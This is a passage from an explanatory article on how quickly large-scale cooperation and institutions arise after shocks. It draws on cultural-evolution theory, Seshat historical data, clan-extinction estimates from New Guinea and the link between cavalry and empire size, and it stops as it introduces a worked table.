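# How fast large-scale cooperation can emerge under pressure: evidence from cultural evolution and history

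## What is cultural evolution, and how is the speed of cooperation measured?

Large-scale cooperation is joint action among many people who are not kin and mostly do not know one another, in which each participant gives something up. Examples include paying taxes and keeping to an agreed limit on fishing. Two fields, cultural evolution and quantitative history, study how quickly societies can extend this kind of cooperation when they need more of it.

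The need for new forms of cooperation often comes with a shock, an event or new technology that makes a society's existing arrangements work much less well. For example, mounted raiders may appear on a frontier that foot soldiers used to hold, or a river that supplies forty villages may begin to dry up. Some societies respond in time with a new form of cooperation, such as a paid army or a court that rations water, but others do not. Currie, Campenni and colleagues (2021), in *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions*, point to many past societies that shrank because they never developed the institutions to control a larger territory or adapt to changed conditions. Whether societies can respond in time is now also a question about transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Whether the past offers any guidance depends on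 what counts as a response to a shock and whether the surviving records can date it.

### Norms, institutions and the free-rider problem

Cultural evolution is change over time in the beliefs, norms, skills and institutions that people learn from one another, and it does not require genetic change. Researchers study it with models of variation, transmission and selection, in which people do things in different ways, others learn from them, and some of those ways last and spread while others die out. Genes pass only from parents to children, whereas people also pick up ideas from teachers, peers and books, and culture changes faster when people learn from their own generation than from their parents, according to OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science. But people also tend to copy the majority, which can keep neighbouring groups different from one another and makes it harder for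 a new practice to get started.

A social norm is a shared rule of behaviour that people follow partly because others expect them to and may punish them if they don't. An institution is a lasting set of rules, with roles and enforcement, that organises how a group acts together. Marriage is an institution in this sense, while a particular bank or university is an organisation. Currie and colleagues report that in some Nepalese irrigation systems, a villager who breaks the rules on water and maintenance has one of their cows shut in a pen in the middle of the village until they pay a fine. Everyone knows whose cow it is, and other villagers may milk it.

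The cow pen is a remedy for free-riding, which means enjoying the results of a joint effort without contributing to it. Suppose ten farmers hold 10 units of grain each, and each can put 1 unit into a common fund for the canal. The canal returns twice the total contributed, and all ten share the return equally, whether or not they contributed. If everyone contributes, the fund of 10 becomes 20, each farmer receives 2, and each ends with 11. If one farmer holds back, the fund of 9 becomes 18 and each farmer receives 1.8, so the nine contributors end with 10.8 and the other farmer ends with 11.8. A farmer gets back only 0.2 of each unit contributed, and so ends with more by holding back, whatever the others do. If all ten reason this way, they stay at 10.

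A reliably collected fine of more than 0.8 units makes contributing the better choice for each participant. With a million participants, people get back almost nothing from their own unit, but a fine of 1 unit is still enough. The fine hardly has to grow with the size of the group, but the work of identifying people who have not contributed, and of paying those who identify them, does grow.

Currie and colleagues built these proportions into a computer simulation in which the players also vote on the level of the fine. It starts with no fine and only 5 per cent of players contributing. Once someone proposes a high enough fine, even free-riders can vote for it, because they expect to gain in the long run from a larger common fund. Contributors then become the majority. The simulation illustrates a mechanism but doesn't estimate how many years the change would take. Its players never change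 their behaviour, and the mix shifts only because more successful players leave more successors.

Enforcement can come from below or from above. *Playing the political game*, a paper on how institutions evolve together with group size and inequality, describes a range from gossip, ridicule and ostracism among hunter-gatherers to punishment by the state. Most societies combine the two, and a tax office works much better where people think they ought to pay. But a conqueror can also force people to dig a canal. The Spanish and Portuguese in Latin America set up a centralised bureaucracy whose rules favoured the colonists and moved wealth to Europe. Such conquerors bring ready-made institutions, so their arrival is weak evidence of how fast the conquered people could have developed their own.

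Conquest requires cooperation among the conquerors. This is parochial cooperation, which increases within a group but stays the same or declines towards outsiders. It matters for the historical record because groups have often expanded through war, and expansion is one way that norms and institutions spread. This is part of cultural group selection, in which groups with particular norms and institutions survive, expand or attract imitators more than other groups do. Roads and granaries are evidence of large-scale organisation, but an archaeologist may not be able to tell from them who agreed to it.

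### Founding time and spread time

The speed of cooperation can be measured as two durations. Founding time is the number of years from a shock until an institution is created in response. Spread time is the number of years from then until the institution works across the population, or the set of groups, that needs it.

In a hypothetical valley of twenty villages, floods become worse in 1310. After a decade of quarrels, three villages set up a dyke board in 1322, with a levy and fines. The other seventeen join one by one, the last in 1370. The founding time is 12 years and the spread time is 48. Since a dyke with gaps protects hardly anyone, the valley is exposed for all 60 years, and dating its response to 1322 would make it look faster than it was.

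Some evidence on what shortens the spread time comes from competing conventions in written English and Spanish. *The Dynamics of Norm Change in the Cultural Evolution of Language* (2018) found that the switch from one convention to another was sharp when a formal institution backed the new one, and slower and smoother when the backing was informal. Nobody can free-ride on a spelling as they can on a levy or an army, so the direction of this effect probably carries over to those cases more than its size does.

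The date of adoption may also be a poor marker of the end of the process. Currie and colleagues dated when Eurasian countries that speak Indo-European languages adopted open, competitive elections since 1800. The more distant a country's language was from that of the United States, the later it adopted them. Several countries adopted elections, lost them and adopted them again, and the pattern was stronger for the last adoption than for the first. The analysis is preliminary and covers one language family, but it suggests that a borrowed institution can take much longer to become stable than to be adopted.

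### Seshat and the century grid

Most attempts to measure cooperation over thousands of years rely on Seshat: Global History Databank, a database of coded features of past societies that researchers started in 2011. It is the main shared dataset of cliodynamics, the study of history with mathematical models and large datasets. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026) collected 127 works in the field for *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, and about three in ten engage with Seshat.

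The unit in Seshat is the polity, a politically independent society of any size from a village or chiefdom to an empire. To choose polities, Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2020), in *The Equinox2020 Seshat Data Release*, divided the world into ten parts and picked three fixed areas in each, one where centralised societies arose early, one where they arose late and one in between. For Europe these are Latium, Iceland and the Paris Basin, respectively. The team later added five more areas. For each area, it lists the polities that held it between the Neolithic and the industrial revolution, and codes each polity as a whole. Research assistants search the literature for facts such as population size or the presence of a given technology, and specialists check the results. Where specialists disagree, Seshat keeps both values, so the largest city of Old Kingdom Egypt is recorded as having either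 30,000 or 50,000 inhabitants.

Seshat's 2020 release holds 47,400 records on 374 polities and 136 variables. Its website has since listed 77 variables on social complexity for 619 polities and 49 on warfare for 376, along with a separate collection on political crises. The current release is Polaris-2026. Seshat still covers only a sample of past polities. *Cliopatria*, a set of maps of the world's states since 3400 BCE, includes more than 1,600 political entities (Bennett, Mutch and colleagues, 2025).

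The most important limit here is time resolution. Seshat samples once a century, and the 2020 release leaves out any polity that held its area only between two century marks. Turchin and colleagues judged a century short enough to catch meaningful change and long enough to avoid recording the same facts twice. Coders do note changes within a polity's lifetime, and some analysts include the short-lived polities. *Inferring Stochastic Dynamics Reveals Atypicality and Irreversibility in Social Change* (2026) assigns a polity that falls between two marks to the preceding mark if that mark is within fifty years of the polity's start. But the standard series still has only one observation per century. In the data, the imaginary valley would have no dyke board in 1300 and a complete one in 1400, and so would a valley that took ninety years to do the same work, or one where an invader built the dyke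 in 1399.

*The Characteristic Time Scale of Cultural Evolution* (Wand and Hoyer, 2022) estimates how long regions took to go from small societies to large states. It uses a composite Seshat score for social complexity, which combines measures such as population, layers of administration and the use of money and writing. Wand and Hoyer lined up 23 areas at the century when each first crossed a threshold score and fitted one S-shaped curve to them all. The climb from the low plateau to the high one took roughly 2,500 years, or about 4,000 with looser definitions of the plateaus. That period spans many shocks and many polities, so it does not measure how long a society needs to respond to one shock. The stretches without an institutional break averaged only some 500 years. The climb was also uneven. *Tempo and Mode in Cultural Macroevolution* (Turchin and Gavrilets, 2021) describes the Seshat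 record as apparent stasis broken by rapid change.

### Why long intervals make change look slow

How fast a culture seems to change depends on how far apart the measurements lie. Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, gathered 573 rates of change in the dimensions of archaeological objects, among them the length of projectile points, the thickness of pots and the depth of pit houses. He compared them with 503 rates of change in the bodies of animals, living and fossil. For each rate he took the average size of a trait at two dates, x₁ and x₂, and the interval Δt between them in millions of years:

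rate = |ln x₂ − ln x₁| / Δt

The unit is the darwin, and one darwin is a change by a factor of e (about 2.72) in a million years. Perreault then fitted a linear mixed model, a regression that allows for the fact that many of the rates come from the same study and the same kind of object. For the cultural rates it gives

ln(rate) = 1.71 − 0.599 ln(Δt)

If cultures changed at a steady pace, the slope would be zero. With a slope of −0.599, the measured rate falls to about a quarter when the interval is ten times as long. The table's figures for a month, a year and a thousand years are Perreault's own estimates, and the figure for a century is calculated from his fitted lines.

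| Interval between measurements | Technology, darwins | Typical change in size | Animal bodies, darwins | Typical change in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About a month | 76,104 | 1% | 76,104 | 1% |
| One year | 21,989 | 2.2% | 14,707 | 1.4% |
| One century | about 1,400 | about 15% | about 380 | about 4% |
| 1,000 years | 349 | 42% | 61 | 6% |

Perreault's main point was that technology changes faster than bodies over any interval longer than about a month. For the speed of cooperation, it matters more that measured rates of change fall as the interval gets longer. The same technologies appear to change some sixteen times more slowly when measured a century apart than a year apart. Much of the yearly change cancels out, as pots get thicker for a while and then thinner again, and functional limits stop many traits from changing far in any direction. A tool that kept growing at the one-year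 rate for a thousand years would end up more than three billion times its original size.

Biologists have found the same pattern, and O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024), in *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, think it is largely a product of noise. An error in measuring a bone is as large over one year as over a million, so dividing it by a short interval gives a high rate. They shuffled the amounts of change at random among the time intervals in five biological datasets and got nearly the same curve. In the largest dataset, a model fitted to the shuffled data explained 85.6 per cent of the variation, against 86.9 per cent for one fitted to the real data. They did not test Perreault's artefacts. Pure noise would give a slope of −1 and a random walk −0.5, so his slope of −0.599 is compatible with a good deal of real random change, but some of the speed at short intervals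 is probably error. Yearly data therefore exaggerate quick changes, whereas century data hide them.

Perreault doubts how far his findings extend to norms, institutions or political structures. His figure of 0.599 should not be applied to institutions such as parliaments, which have no length to measure. A safer lesson from his work is that the measured speed of change depends on the time between observations. A historian with annual tax records will find faster change than one with a reading every hundred years, even if both are studying the same country, so a contrast between quick modern reforms and slow ancient ones may reflect little more than the sources.

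### Missing failures

Survivorship bias also distorts the picture, because societies that failed to respond leave fewer records than those that succeeded. Suppose that ten valleys face the floods. In four, people set up dyke boards after 15 years on average, and their accounts survive. In the other six, people scatter. A historian who reads the accounts will conclude that people in flooded valleys set up dyke boards in about 15 years, although in six of the ten valleys they never did.

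The measurements above also leave out some cases. Archaeologists often cannot tell whether a population changed its tools quickly or was replaced by newcomers, so Perreault used only places where the same population seemed to have stayed. He warns that the fastest changes may be missing as a result. Wand and Hoyer had to drop 12 of their 35 areas, including every one in Oceania and Australia, because these never crossed the complexity threshold. Seshat deliberately includes late-developing areas to avoid sampling only successful cases, but an analysis that requires a threshold still excludes the areas that did not reach it.

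Gaps in the record can also mislead even when no society has failed. In 2019 a paper in *Nature* using Seshat data reported that complex societies came before belief in moralising gods. The journal retracted it in 2021. As Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos recount, Beheim and colleagues had shown that most of the relevant data points were missing and that the analysis had treated them as evidence that such beliefs were absent. Using only the observed data reversed the result.

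Conquest also introduces error. Seshat gives each place the score of whichever polity holds it, so when Upper Egypt passed from its own dynasties to Persian, Ptolemaic and Roman rulers, its series continued each time with the new ruler's institutions. Wand and Hoyer note that a region annexed by a more developed polity inherits the invader's high score and may jump up the curve, so they repeated their analysis on unbroken stretches only. In the full series, a people's failure to organise a defence in time can appear as a sudden gain in complexity.

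## How quickly does a cooperative norm spread between groups?

A cooperative institution such as a dyke board spreads from one valley to the next when the people there set up their own or when people who already have one move in. Cultural group selection covers both cases. Estimates of how long this takes range from a few decades to several thousand years, depending on which process is at work.

### Why neighbouring groups stay different

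Selection between groups only works on groups that differ, and migration tends to make neighbouring groups alike. This effect is strong for genes, because people who marry into other groups take their genes with them. Any gene that led its carriers to make sacrifices for the group would also become rarer within the group, as people who enjoyed the benefits without making the sacrifices outreproduced them.

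The balance between the two pressures can be written as a condition. Let F be the share of all the variation in a trait that lies between groups, so that F is 0 if the groups are all alike and 1 if all the differences are between groups and none are inside them. A trait that costs the individual but helps the group spreads only if

B / C > (1 − F) / F

Here B is how much a group's members gain on average as the trait becomes more common among them, and C is how much a person loses, relative to others in the group, by having it. The gain has to be 99 times the loss if F is 0.01, but only nine times if F is 0.1. Comparisons of attitude surveys with genetic data put F for culture at roughly ten times F for genes among neighbouring peoples. This is the main reason for thinking that group selection could work on norms even if it rarely works on genes.

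Two mechanisms might keep F high, and Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson developed much of the theory behind both. One is conformity, the tendency to copy the majority more often than its share of the population would warrant. In a village where 80 per cent of people share their catch, a newcomer who copied somebody at random would become a sharer 80 per cent of the time, while a conformist newcomer might do so 95 per cent of the time. When migrants conform in this way, the village's norm survives their arrival.

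The other is punishment, which can hold any rule in place if the fine is large enough, whether the rule requires people to repair canals or harms everyone. Punishment on its own would therefore leave different villages with different rules, some useful and some not, and competition between villages would determine which rules spread. Where fines make obeying a rule the better choice for each person, C in the condition above falls to zero, and any benefit to the group is enough to satisfy it.

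Punishing takes time and makes enemies, so everyone would rather leave it to someone else. Boyd argues that punishing can itself become a norm, so that people also punish those who fail to punish. A simpler solution is to reward the enforcers, as in the Nepalese villages where neighbours may milk the impounded cow.

### Clans in highland New Guinea

Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995), in *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, used ethnographies of clan warfare in New Guinea to examine whether real groups die out often enough for selection between groups to matter. Clans that lost a war often ceased to exist, but most of their members survived and fled to other groups, which took them in, as Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002) point out in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*. Refugees on that scale carry their genes into the winning groups and so wipe out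 the genetic differences that selection would need. Cultural differences can survive if the refugees adopt their hosts' norms, which seems to happen fairly quickly. Zhang and Mace (2021), in *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective*, cite the Comanche of North America, whose captives and their children became Comanche within one or two generations.

Soltis and colleagues estimated from clan extinction rates in New Guinea that a norm which helped its group would need 500 to 1,000 years to reach most groups. In *The New Guinea Puzzle*, Peter Turchin reports that between 1.6 and 31.3 per cent of clans died out in each 25-year generation, with a median of 16.7 per cent. The figure was 18 per cent among the Mae Enga, where by one estimate 35 per cent of men died of causes related to war. Zhang and Mace give a rounder figure of 10 per cent per generation for the same study.

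The arithmetic is short. Take 100 clans, 10 of which have the norm, and suppose that 10 per cent of the clans without it die out in each generation. After 25 years, 9 of the 90 have gone and 91 clans remain. Copies of the survivors fill the empty places, so the share with the norm is now 10 in 91, or 11 per cent. In general, if q is the share of clans with the norm, the odds q/(1 − q) rise by a factor of 1/0.9 in each generation. Going from 10 per cent of clans to 90 per cent means going from odds of 1/9 to odds of 9, which is a factor of 81, and the number of generations is

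n = ln 81 / ln(1/0.9) = 4.394 / 0.1054 ≈ 42

At 25 years each, that comes to about 1,040 years, and the norm takes half of that time to reach half of the clans. The same formula gives the other rows below.

| Share of clans without the norm that die out per generation | Generations to go from 10% to 90% of clans | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% (lowest rate in New Guinea) | 272 | about 6,800 |
| 10% | 42 | about 1,040 |
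| 16.7% (median rate) | 24 | about 600 |
| 31.3% (highest rate) | 12 | about 290 |

These figures favour the theory because they assume that every clan that died out did so because it lacked the norm. If clans with the norm also died out, at 5 per cent per generation against 10 per cent for the others, the spread would take about 2,030 years. Nobody knows the real difference in extinction rates. Richerson and colleagues concede that the New Guinea cases held little information about which norms the wars might have favoured. The 500 to 1,000 years, based on ethnographers' counts of the clans that disappeared, is an estimate of how fast a norm could have spread if it had determined which clans disappeared.

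The estimate also applies to clans, which are very small. Turchin notes that whole language groups in New Guinea almost never died out, and the island still has more than 1,000 languages. A norm could have spread through the clans of one people in a millennium without reaching the neighboring people. Turchin thinks this is why so much fighting produced no large states there.

The Nuer and the Dinka, cattle-keeping peoples of southern Sudan, are a better case in one respect, because we know which custom made the difference. Richerson and colleagues draw on the anthropologist Raymond Kelly, who traced how the Nuer's rules on bridewealth, the cattle that a groom's family hands over, held together larger tribes than the Dinka had, so the Nuer could send more men to a fight. The Nuer expanded rapidly at the Dinka's expense in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and absorbed many of them.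 This spread was far quicker than the New Guinea estimate, but anthropologists remember it because it is one of the most dramatic expansions in the ethnographic record.

### Imitation, migration and deliberate choice

A norm can spread between groups without war, since people can copy what they see in neighbouring groups. In *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population*, Boyd and Richerson (2002) modelled a population divided into groups whose members copy people who are doing better than they are, mostly inside their own group but sometimes outside it. They found that a norm that benefits the group can spread rapidly under plausible conditions.

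In a simplified example with invented numbers, villagers follow either rule A (everyone works on the canal) or rule B (everyone digs a private well). Someone who follows A earns 3 units times the share of the village that follows A, and someone who follows B earns 2 units times the share that follows B. Villagers each earn 3 units if everyone follows A, compared with 2 if everyone follows B. But in a village where everyone follows B, the first few people to switch to A earn almost nothing and soon switch back. People who follow A earn more than those who follow B only once more than 40 per cent of the village follows A.

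Suppose each villager compares earnings with one other person every year, and has a 20 per cent chance of copying that person for each unit by which they earn more. Comparisons within the village favour B, while comparisons with the next village, which already follows A, favour A. If 10 per cent of comparisons are with the next village, A levels off at about 8 per cent of the villagers. Above about 13 per cent, A takes over. At 20 per cent, A passes 40 per cent of the villagers after about 16 years and reaches 90 per cent after 24.

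The third village can then copy the second, and so on, at roughly one village per generation. Ten villages along a river would need about 240 years. That figure is only an illustration, since halving the willingness to copy would double it. Below a threshold of contact, which doesn't depend on the willingness to copy, the norm never spreads to the next village.

Imitation has another advantage over conquest. Clans that replace other clans bring all their norms with them, good and bad, but Boyd and Richerson showed that copying lets useful norms from different groups combine. A village might copy its water court from one neighbor and its grain store from another.

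The model starts with one group that already has the norm, so it estimates how long the norm takes to spread but not how long it takes to arise. It also requires cooperators to do at least as well as the free-riders around them. *Cultural group selection and human cooperation* (Smith, 2020) reports that when people in economic experiments copy whoever earns most, cooperation often falls, because the highest earners tend to be the most selfish. For the norm to spread, people therefore have to copy some kind of enforcement along with it.

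Outsiders cannot easily see how a group enforces its norms. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* contrasts the antenna on a boat, which other crews can spot and copy, with a good bookkeeping system, which might spread only because crews without one fail. Rules are also hard to try out on a small scale, since a court cannot work if only three families recognise it. Even a conspicuous success can take a long time to be copied. German dye makers backed by university chemists built the first industrial research laboratories and dominated the world market by 1900, but British and American firms and governments did not copy the system on a large scale until after the Second World War.

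A norm can also spread when people move to groups that already have it. Suppose that 10 per cent of a population lives in groups with a working institution, and that 1 per cent of everyone else moves to join them each year and follows the local rules. After about 220 years, 90 per cent of the population lives under the institution. If 3 per cent move each year, it takes about 72 years. In laboratory games, players who can choose tend to leave groups that cannot punish free-riders for groups that can, which suggests that people do move for this reason. However, the receiving groups have to let people in and teach them the rules faster than they arrive. The places the migrants leave also still lack what the institution could have provided there, such as a dyke.

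The fastest route is for a group to deliberately change its own rules. In the 1970s, fishers from Alanya, in Turkey, were exhausting their stocks. After a decade of trial and error, they settled on a system of fishing rights that made cheating easy to detect and punish. Smith takes the case from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and uses it to show that a group can change its rules without conquering or copying another. If every village could do the same, the spread time would no longer depend on generations of turnover, and a whole coast might change in little more than the decade Alanya took. In Ostrom's work on Californian groundwater, water users in some basins designed their own institutions, and surrounding districts then borrowed and adapted them.

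Alanya is a favourable case, though, because its fishers shared one harbour and one problem and did not need anyone else's consent. Groups that redesign their rules also draw heavily on what they already know. Medieval Genoa's merchants relied on personal reputation until they were too busy to keep track of one another, then adopted a legal system modelled on Roman law, which the Church had preserved in its own courts.

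### Does group selection matter?

Several critics doubt that selection between groups explains much of human cooperation. The biologist Laurent Lehmann and colleagues raised the most technical objection by comparing genetic and cultural versions of the same models. Culture made helping easier to evolve when the cultural trait affected how many children people had, but could make it harder when the trait spread by imitation. In the genetic models, a productive group sends some of its offspring elsewhere, which reduces competition at home. When outsiders imitate a group, nobody leaves it, so its members keep competing with the people they help.

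Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) replied that the two sides had started from different assumptions. In Lehmann's models, migration mostly overwhelms local adaptation, so lasting differences between groups don't form. In their own models, people adapt to local norms quickly enough for groups to settle into different stable patterns, as the two villages did above. They think their assumptions better fit the observed differences between societies. They seem to have the stronger case, given how much culture varies between neighbours, but their theory should fail where migration is heavy and people are slow to take up local rules.

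Geography can also slow a norm's spread. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (2021) mentions a cancellation effect between groups, which makes costly cooperation harder to evolve, though not impossible. When a successful group expands into neighbouring land, its new neighbours are soon copies of itself, so it has no advantage over them. The New Guinea estimate leaves this out because it assumes that replacements are scattered at random. With local replacement, the norm could gain only along its frontier and would take longer than the estimated millennium to spread.

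The psychologist Steven Pinker objects to the concept of group selection. In natural selection, copying errors arise blindly and the variants that leave the most copies spread. Empires don't reproduce like that, he argues, and a ruler who reorganises an army does it on purpose. The economist Jason Collins raises a related doubt about the imitation model in *Boyd and Richerson's group selection*. He questions why it should be called group selection if people copy a norm from the next village because they expect to gain. Richerson and colleagues answer that evolutionary models can easily include deliberate choices as long as people can't foresee everything. Much of this disagreement is about terminology and doesn't change the calculations. Pinker's point about purpose does affect speed, because a group that can design a remedy doesn't have to wait for one to arise by accident.

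Smith takes that thought furthest, and his review is the most useful of the critiques because it separates claims that the literature often conflates. He accepts that groups compete and that larger, better organised ones have displaced others throughout history, but he doubts the mechanisms that are supposed to keep groups different. Experiments seldom find the blind conformity that the theory needs, especially in matters of cooperation. People do punish rule-breakers, but in experiments that compared the two explanations, they punished selectively, in ways that brought them more cooperation later. Stated norms also don't always predict behaviour. Mukogodo parents in Kenya, for example, say they prefer sons but invest more in daughters. In Smith's account, people bargain over institutions for their own benefit, and the results often help the group too because their fortunes are tied to it.

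*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (2015) disputes an earlier step in the argument, calling it premature to conclude that competition between groups is needed to select good behaviours. One of Boyd and Richerson's early models sustained a good deal of cooperation simply because some people punished free-riders. Theorists needed group competition only after a later model, in which punishers also punished cooperators who failed to punish, showed that punishment could sustain any behaviour, good or bad. The 2015 paper questions whether real people punish non-punishers at all.

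*Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (2020) offers some newer evidence for the theory. It reports a survey of 759 people from nine clans in four herding peoples of Kenya. As the theory predicts, people were more willing to cooperate with members of groups whose norms resembled their own. But the survey covers only one point in time, so it can't show how long this pattern took to form. The pattern might also arise simply because people with similar norms are easier to deal with.

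If the critics are right, the estimate of 500 to 1,000 years is weakened most, because the arithmetic above assumes that a clan with the norm keeps it for as long as the clan lasts. Smith cites studies in which cooperation among foragers changed within a single generation. Suppose that in each generation 5 per cent of the clans with the norm drop it, while 10 per cent of the clans without it die out. The norm would then never spread beyond half of the clans. If 10 per cent dropped it, it could not spread at all. Slow selection works only if clans pass the norm on very faithfully, and the evidence that they do so is weakest for cooperation.

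Smith's criticism weakens the case for the faster routes much less, because they depend on people noticing that a rule would leave them better off, which he thinks people are good at. He accepts that copying and migration spread norms faster than conquest does, but doubts that even they explain the fastest changes. For norms that people can see, understand and benefit from, a few years to a few generations is a better estimate than a millennium, at least where groups are in close contact.

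Some of the most important norms mainly benefit groups other than the one that adopts them. If forty villages share a shrinking river, a village that rations its own water mostly leaves more for the other thirty-nine. Copying another village's rules or designing better ones within a single village doesn't change that. Competition between the villages makes the problem worse, because a village that takes more water grows faster. To solve it, the villages have to act as one group. Historically, a threat from an outside group has often brought that about, but the world as a whole has no outside group to unite against.

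## How long did war take to produce large states?

Turchin and his colleagues consider war the most important of the outside threats that can make separate communities act as one group. In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) tested this idea against its main rivals and estimated how long large states took to form. In a typical region, about two thousand years passed between the spread of farming and the first large state. After cavalry arrived, very large empires took only three or four centuries to appear. Turchin's *The Great Holocene Transformation* (2025) builds these results into a general theory of why 99.9 per cent of people now live in states.

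### Seventeen candidate causes

The 2022 study covers 373 societies in 35 regions between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE, using Seshat data for each century. Turchin and colleagues measured the growth of states in three ways. Social scale combines a polity's population, territory and largest settlement size on a logarithmic scale, where 3 stands for about 1,000 people and 6 for about a million. Hierarchy is the average number of military, administrative and settlement levels. The government score counts how many of 11 features a polity had, such as full-time officials, professional judges and examinations for office.

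The 17 candidate causes come from rival theories. Two concern farming (the yield in tonnes per hectare, and the number of years since farming became common in the region). Eight reflect the idea that states grew because there was more to manage (public works, irrigation, cities, markets, money, writing, population size and territory size). Three concern domination by an elite (class divisions, long chains of command, and grain that rulers can easily store and seize), and two concern religion (gods who punish wrongdoing, and human sacrifice). The last two concern war. One summarises 46 variables on weapons, armour, fortifications and military transport, and the other is 0, 1 or 2 for a society that had neither iron nor mounted warfare, one of them, or both.

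The team used dynamic regression, which predicts a region's score in one century from its own score and the candidate causes a century earlier. If cavalry in 500 BCE helps predict the size of polities in 400 BCE, beyond what their size in 500 BCE predicts, then cavalry counts as a cause in this limited sense. Each of the 17 candidates can be in or out of the equation, which gives up to 2¹⁷ = 131,072 combinations. Turchin and colleagues tried them all and ranked them with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises every extra variable.

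Iron and cavalry had the strongest effect on all three measures. The general stock of weapons had a further effect, clear for hierarchy and government but weak for scale. Farm yield and the age of farming also helped to predict all three measures, though the age of farming did so only weakly for government. Nothing else had a consistent effect, and public works, irrigation, markets and money dropped out altogether. The best equations that combined farming with such management variables but left out war scored 23 to 63 points worse on the criterion, where a gap of 10 normally means the weaker model has essentially no support.

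Large states might have produced better weapons, rather than the reverse. An earlier study by the same team, *Rise of the war machines* (2021), found little sign of this. Military technology advanced with world population, links between regions, and the arrival of iron and horse riding, while a state's size and quality of government played no major role. Stateless people on the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas invented mounted warfare, which spread to farming empires such as China, where horses were hard to obtain in sufficient numbers. *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe predict the evolution* (Currie, Turchin and colleagues, 2020) reached a similar conclusion from geographic evidence. This is good evidence that cavalry came to most states from outside, and it makes the case that war produced large states much stronger than the regression alone does.

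### From a new weapon to a large empire

Turchin and colleagues measured the lag between farming and the first large state in 88 regions where farming was common by 500 BCE. They counted a state as large if it controlled at least 100,000 square kilometres, about the size of Iceland. The most common lag was two thousand years. In 23 per cent of the regions, about twenty, no such state had formed by 1500, when European expansion began. Some of these regions may have needed more time, since one that took up farming in 500 BCE had only two thousand years before the 1500 cutoff.

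| Change | Large states that followed | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Farming | First state of at least 100,000 km² in a region | Most often about 2,000 years |
| Bronze weapons, from about 3000 BCE | Akkad in Mesopotamia and Old Kingdom Egypt, the first states of that size anywhere | No estimate |
| Chariots and composite bows | The Hittites and Shang China, about ten times larger than earlier states, and New Kingdom Egypt, at over 1 million km² | No estimate |
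| Cavalry, from about 1000 BCE | Very large empires, the biggest over 3 million km² | 3 to 4 centuries |
| Gunpowder | European colonial empires | 3 to 4 centuries |

The lag after cavalry was similar in every major part of Eurasia, but the lag after iron varied widely. Turchin and colleagues conclude that the horse is the better predictor of very large empires, although cavalry and iron spread so closely together that the regression couldn't separate their effects.

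Each of these lags ends when one winner has become very large. It includes the time taken to build new armies and tax systems, and the time that polities with these institutions needed to conquer or absorb the many smaller ones that make up an empire of 3 million square kilometres. We therefore can't use the lag to work out how quickly a single kingdom reorganised after its neighbours began riding horses.

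Rulers absorbed other polities slowly because they had to do it in stages. Turchin uses France as his example in *Multilevel Selection II*. Before the Roman conquest, some 300 tribes lived in Gaul, most of them in one of about 60 confederations, and the Romans turned both levels into administrative districts. When the Carolingian empire collapsed in the ninth century, it broke first into kingdoms, then into duchies and counties, and in places into the lands around single castles. The Capetian kings had to rebuild from the lowest level, taking castles around Paris one by one. Dukes always had a reason to secede, since they could then keep their provinces' taxes.

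The Americas provide a partial check, because horses arrived there late. Central Mexico took up farming at about the same time as southern Europe, around 6000 BCE, but had no empire comparable to Rome before 1500. The Aztecs had bows, stone-bladed broadswords and a capital of at least 150,000 people, yet controlled less than 30,000 square kilometres. Turchin and colleagues attribute this mainly to the need to move troops and supplies on foot. After the Spanish brought horses in the sixteenth century, the Comanche built a confederation that dominated the southern Great Plains in the eighteenth. This took about two centuries, somewhat less than in Eurasia, though the United States overran the Comanche, so we don't know how much further their confederation would have grown.

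The Inca fit the theory badly. In roughly the century before the Spanish arrived, they built the largest empire in the Americas without iron weapons or cavalry. Turchin and colleagues point out that the Andes had llamas, which can carry supplies. In *Toward a New Universal History?*, a review essay on Turchin's book, the historian Walter Scheidel (2026) replies that llamas do little to explain such a vast and diverse empire, and that the 2022 study glossed over the problem. One exception doesn't refute an average over 35 regions, but it shows that three or four centuries was not a minimum and that a society could reach this size without the technology that matters most in the regression.

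### Long plateaus and short bursts

Turchin and colleagues also averaged the scale of the three largest polities in Seshat for each century from 3500 BCE to 1500 CE. The average rose through the third millennium BCE, stalled in the second, climbed steeply in the first, and then fluctuated around the same level for 1,500 years. The largest empires covered about 3 million square kilometres for nearly two thousand years, until gunpowder made bigger ones possible. The maximum size of empires had fallen earlier, when the big chariot-age states collapsed in the crisis at the end of the Bronze Age.

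Biologists call a pattern of long stability and sudden change punctuated equilibrium. Turchin and colleagues think another description fits better. In their account, farming and military technology set a level of scale that a region can sustain, and polities drift back towards that level after a disturbance. When a new technology raises the level, a burst of growth follows. Their fitted equation for social scale, with each step lasting a century, is

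Scaleₜ₊₁ = −0.24 + 1.2 Scaleₜ − 0.04 Scaleₜ² + 0.10 Yield + 0.00002 Age + 0.16 IronCav + error

Yield is in tonnes per hectare, Age is the number of years since the region took up farming, and IronCav is the score of 0, 1 or 2 for iron and cavalry. The squared term limits growth because it increases faster than the term before it as a society gets larger. One plausible reason for this limit is that provincial rulers would rather keep their own taxes, but the equation can't show whether that is the cause.

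A worked example shows how fast the equation moves. The arithmetic is not from the 2022 study, but follows from putting round numbers into its equation. Take a region with a yield of 1 tonne per hectare, where people have farmed for 3,000 years, and hold both figures fixed. The constant terms then add up to −0.24 + 0.10 + 0.06 = −0.08. Scale stops changing when next century's value equals this century's:

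S = −0.08 + 1.2S − 0.04S², or S² − 5S + 2 = 0

The larger solution is 4.56, which corresponds to about 36,000 people. The arrival of both iron and cavalry adds 2 × 0.16 = 0.32 to the right-hand side, and the condition becomes

S² − 5S − 6 = 0

The solution is now 6.00, or a million people. Starting from 4.56 and applying the equation once per century gives the following path.

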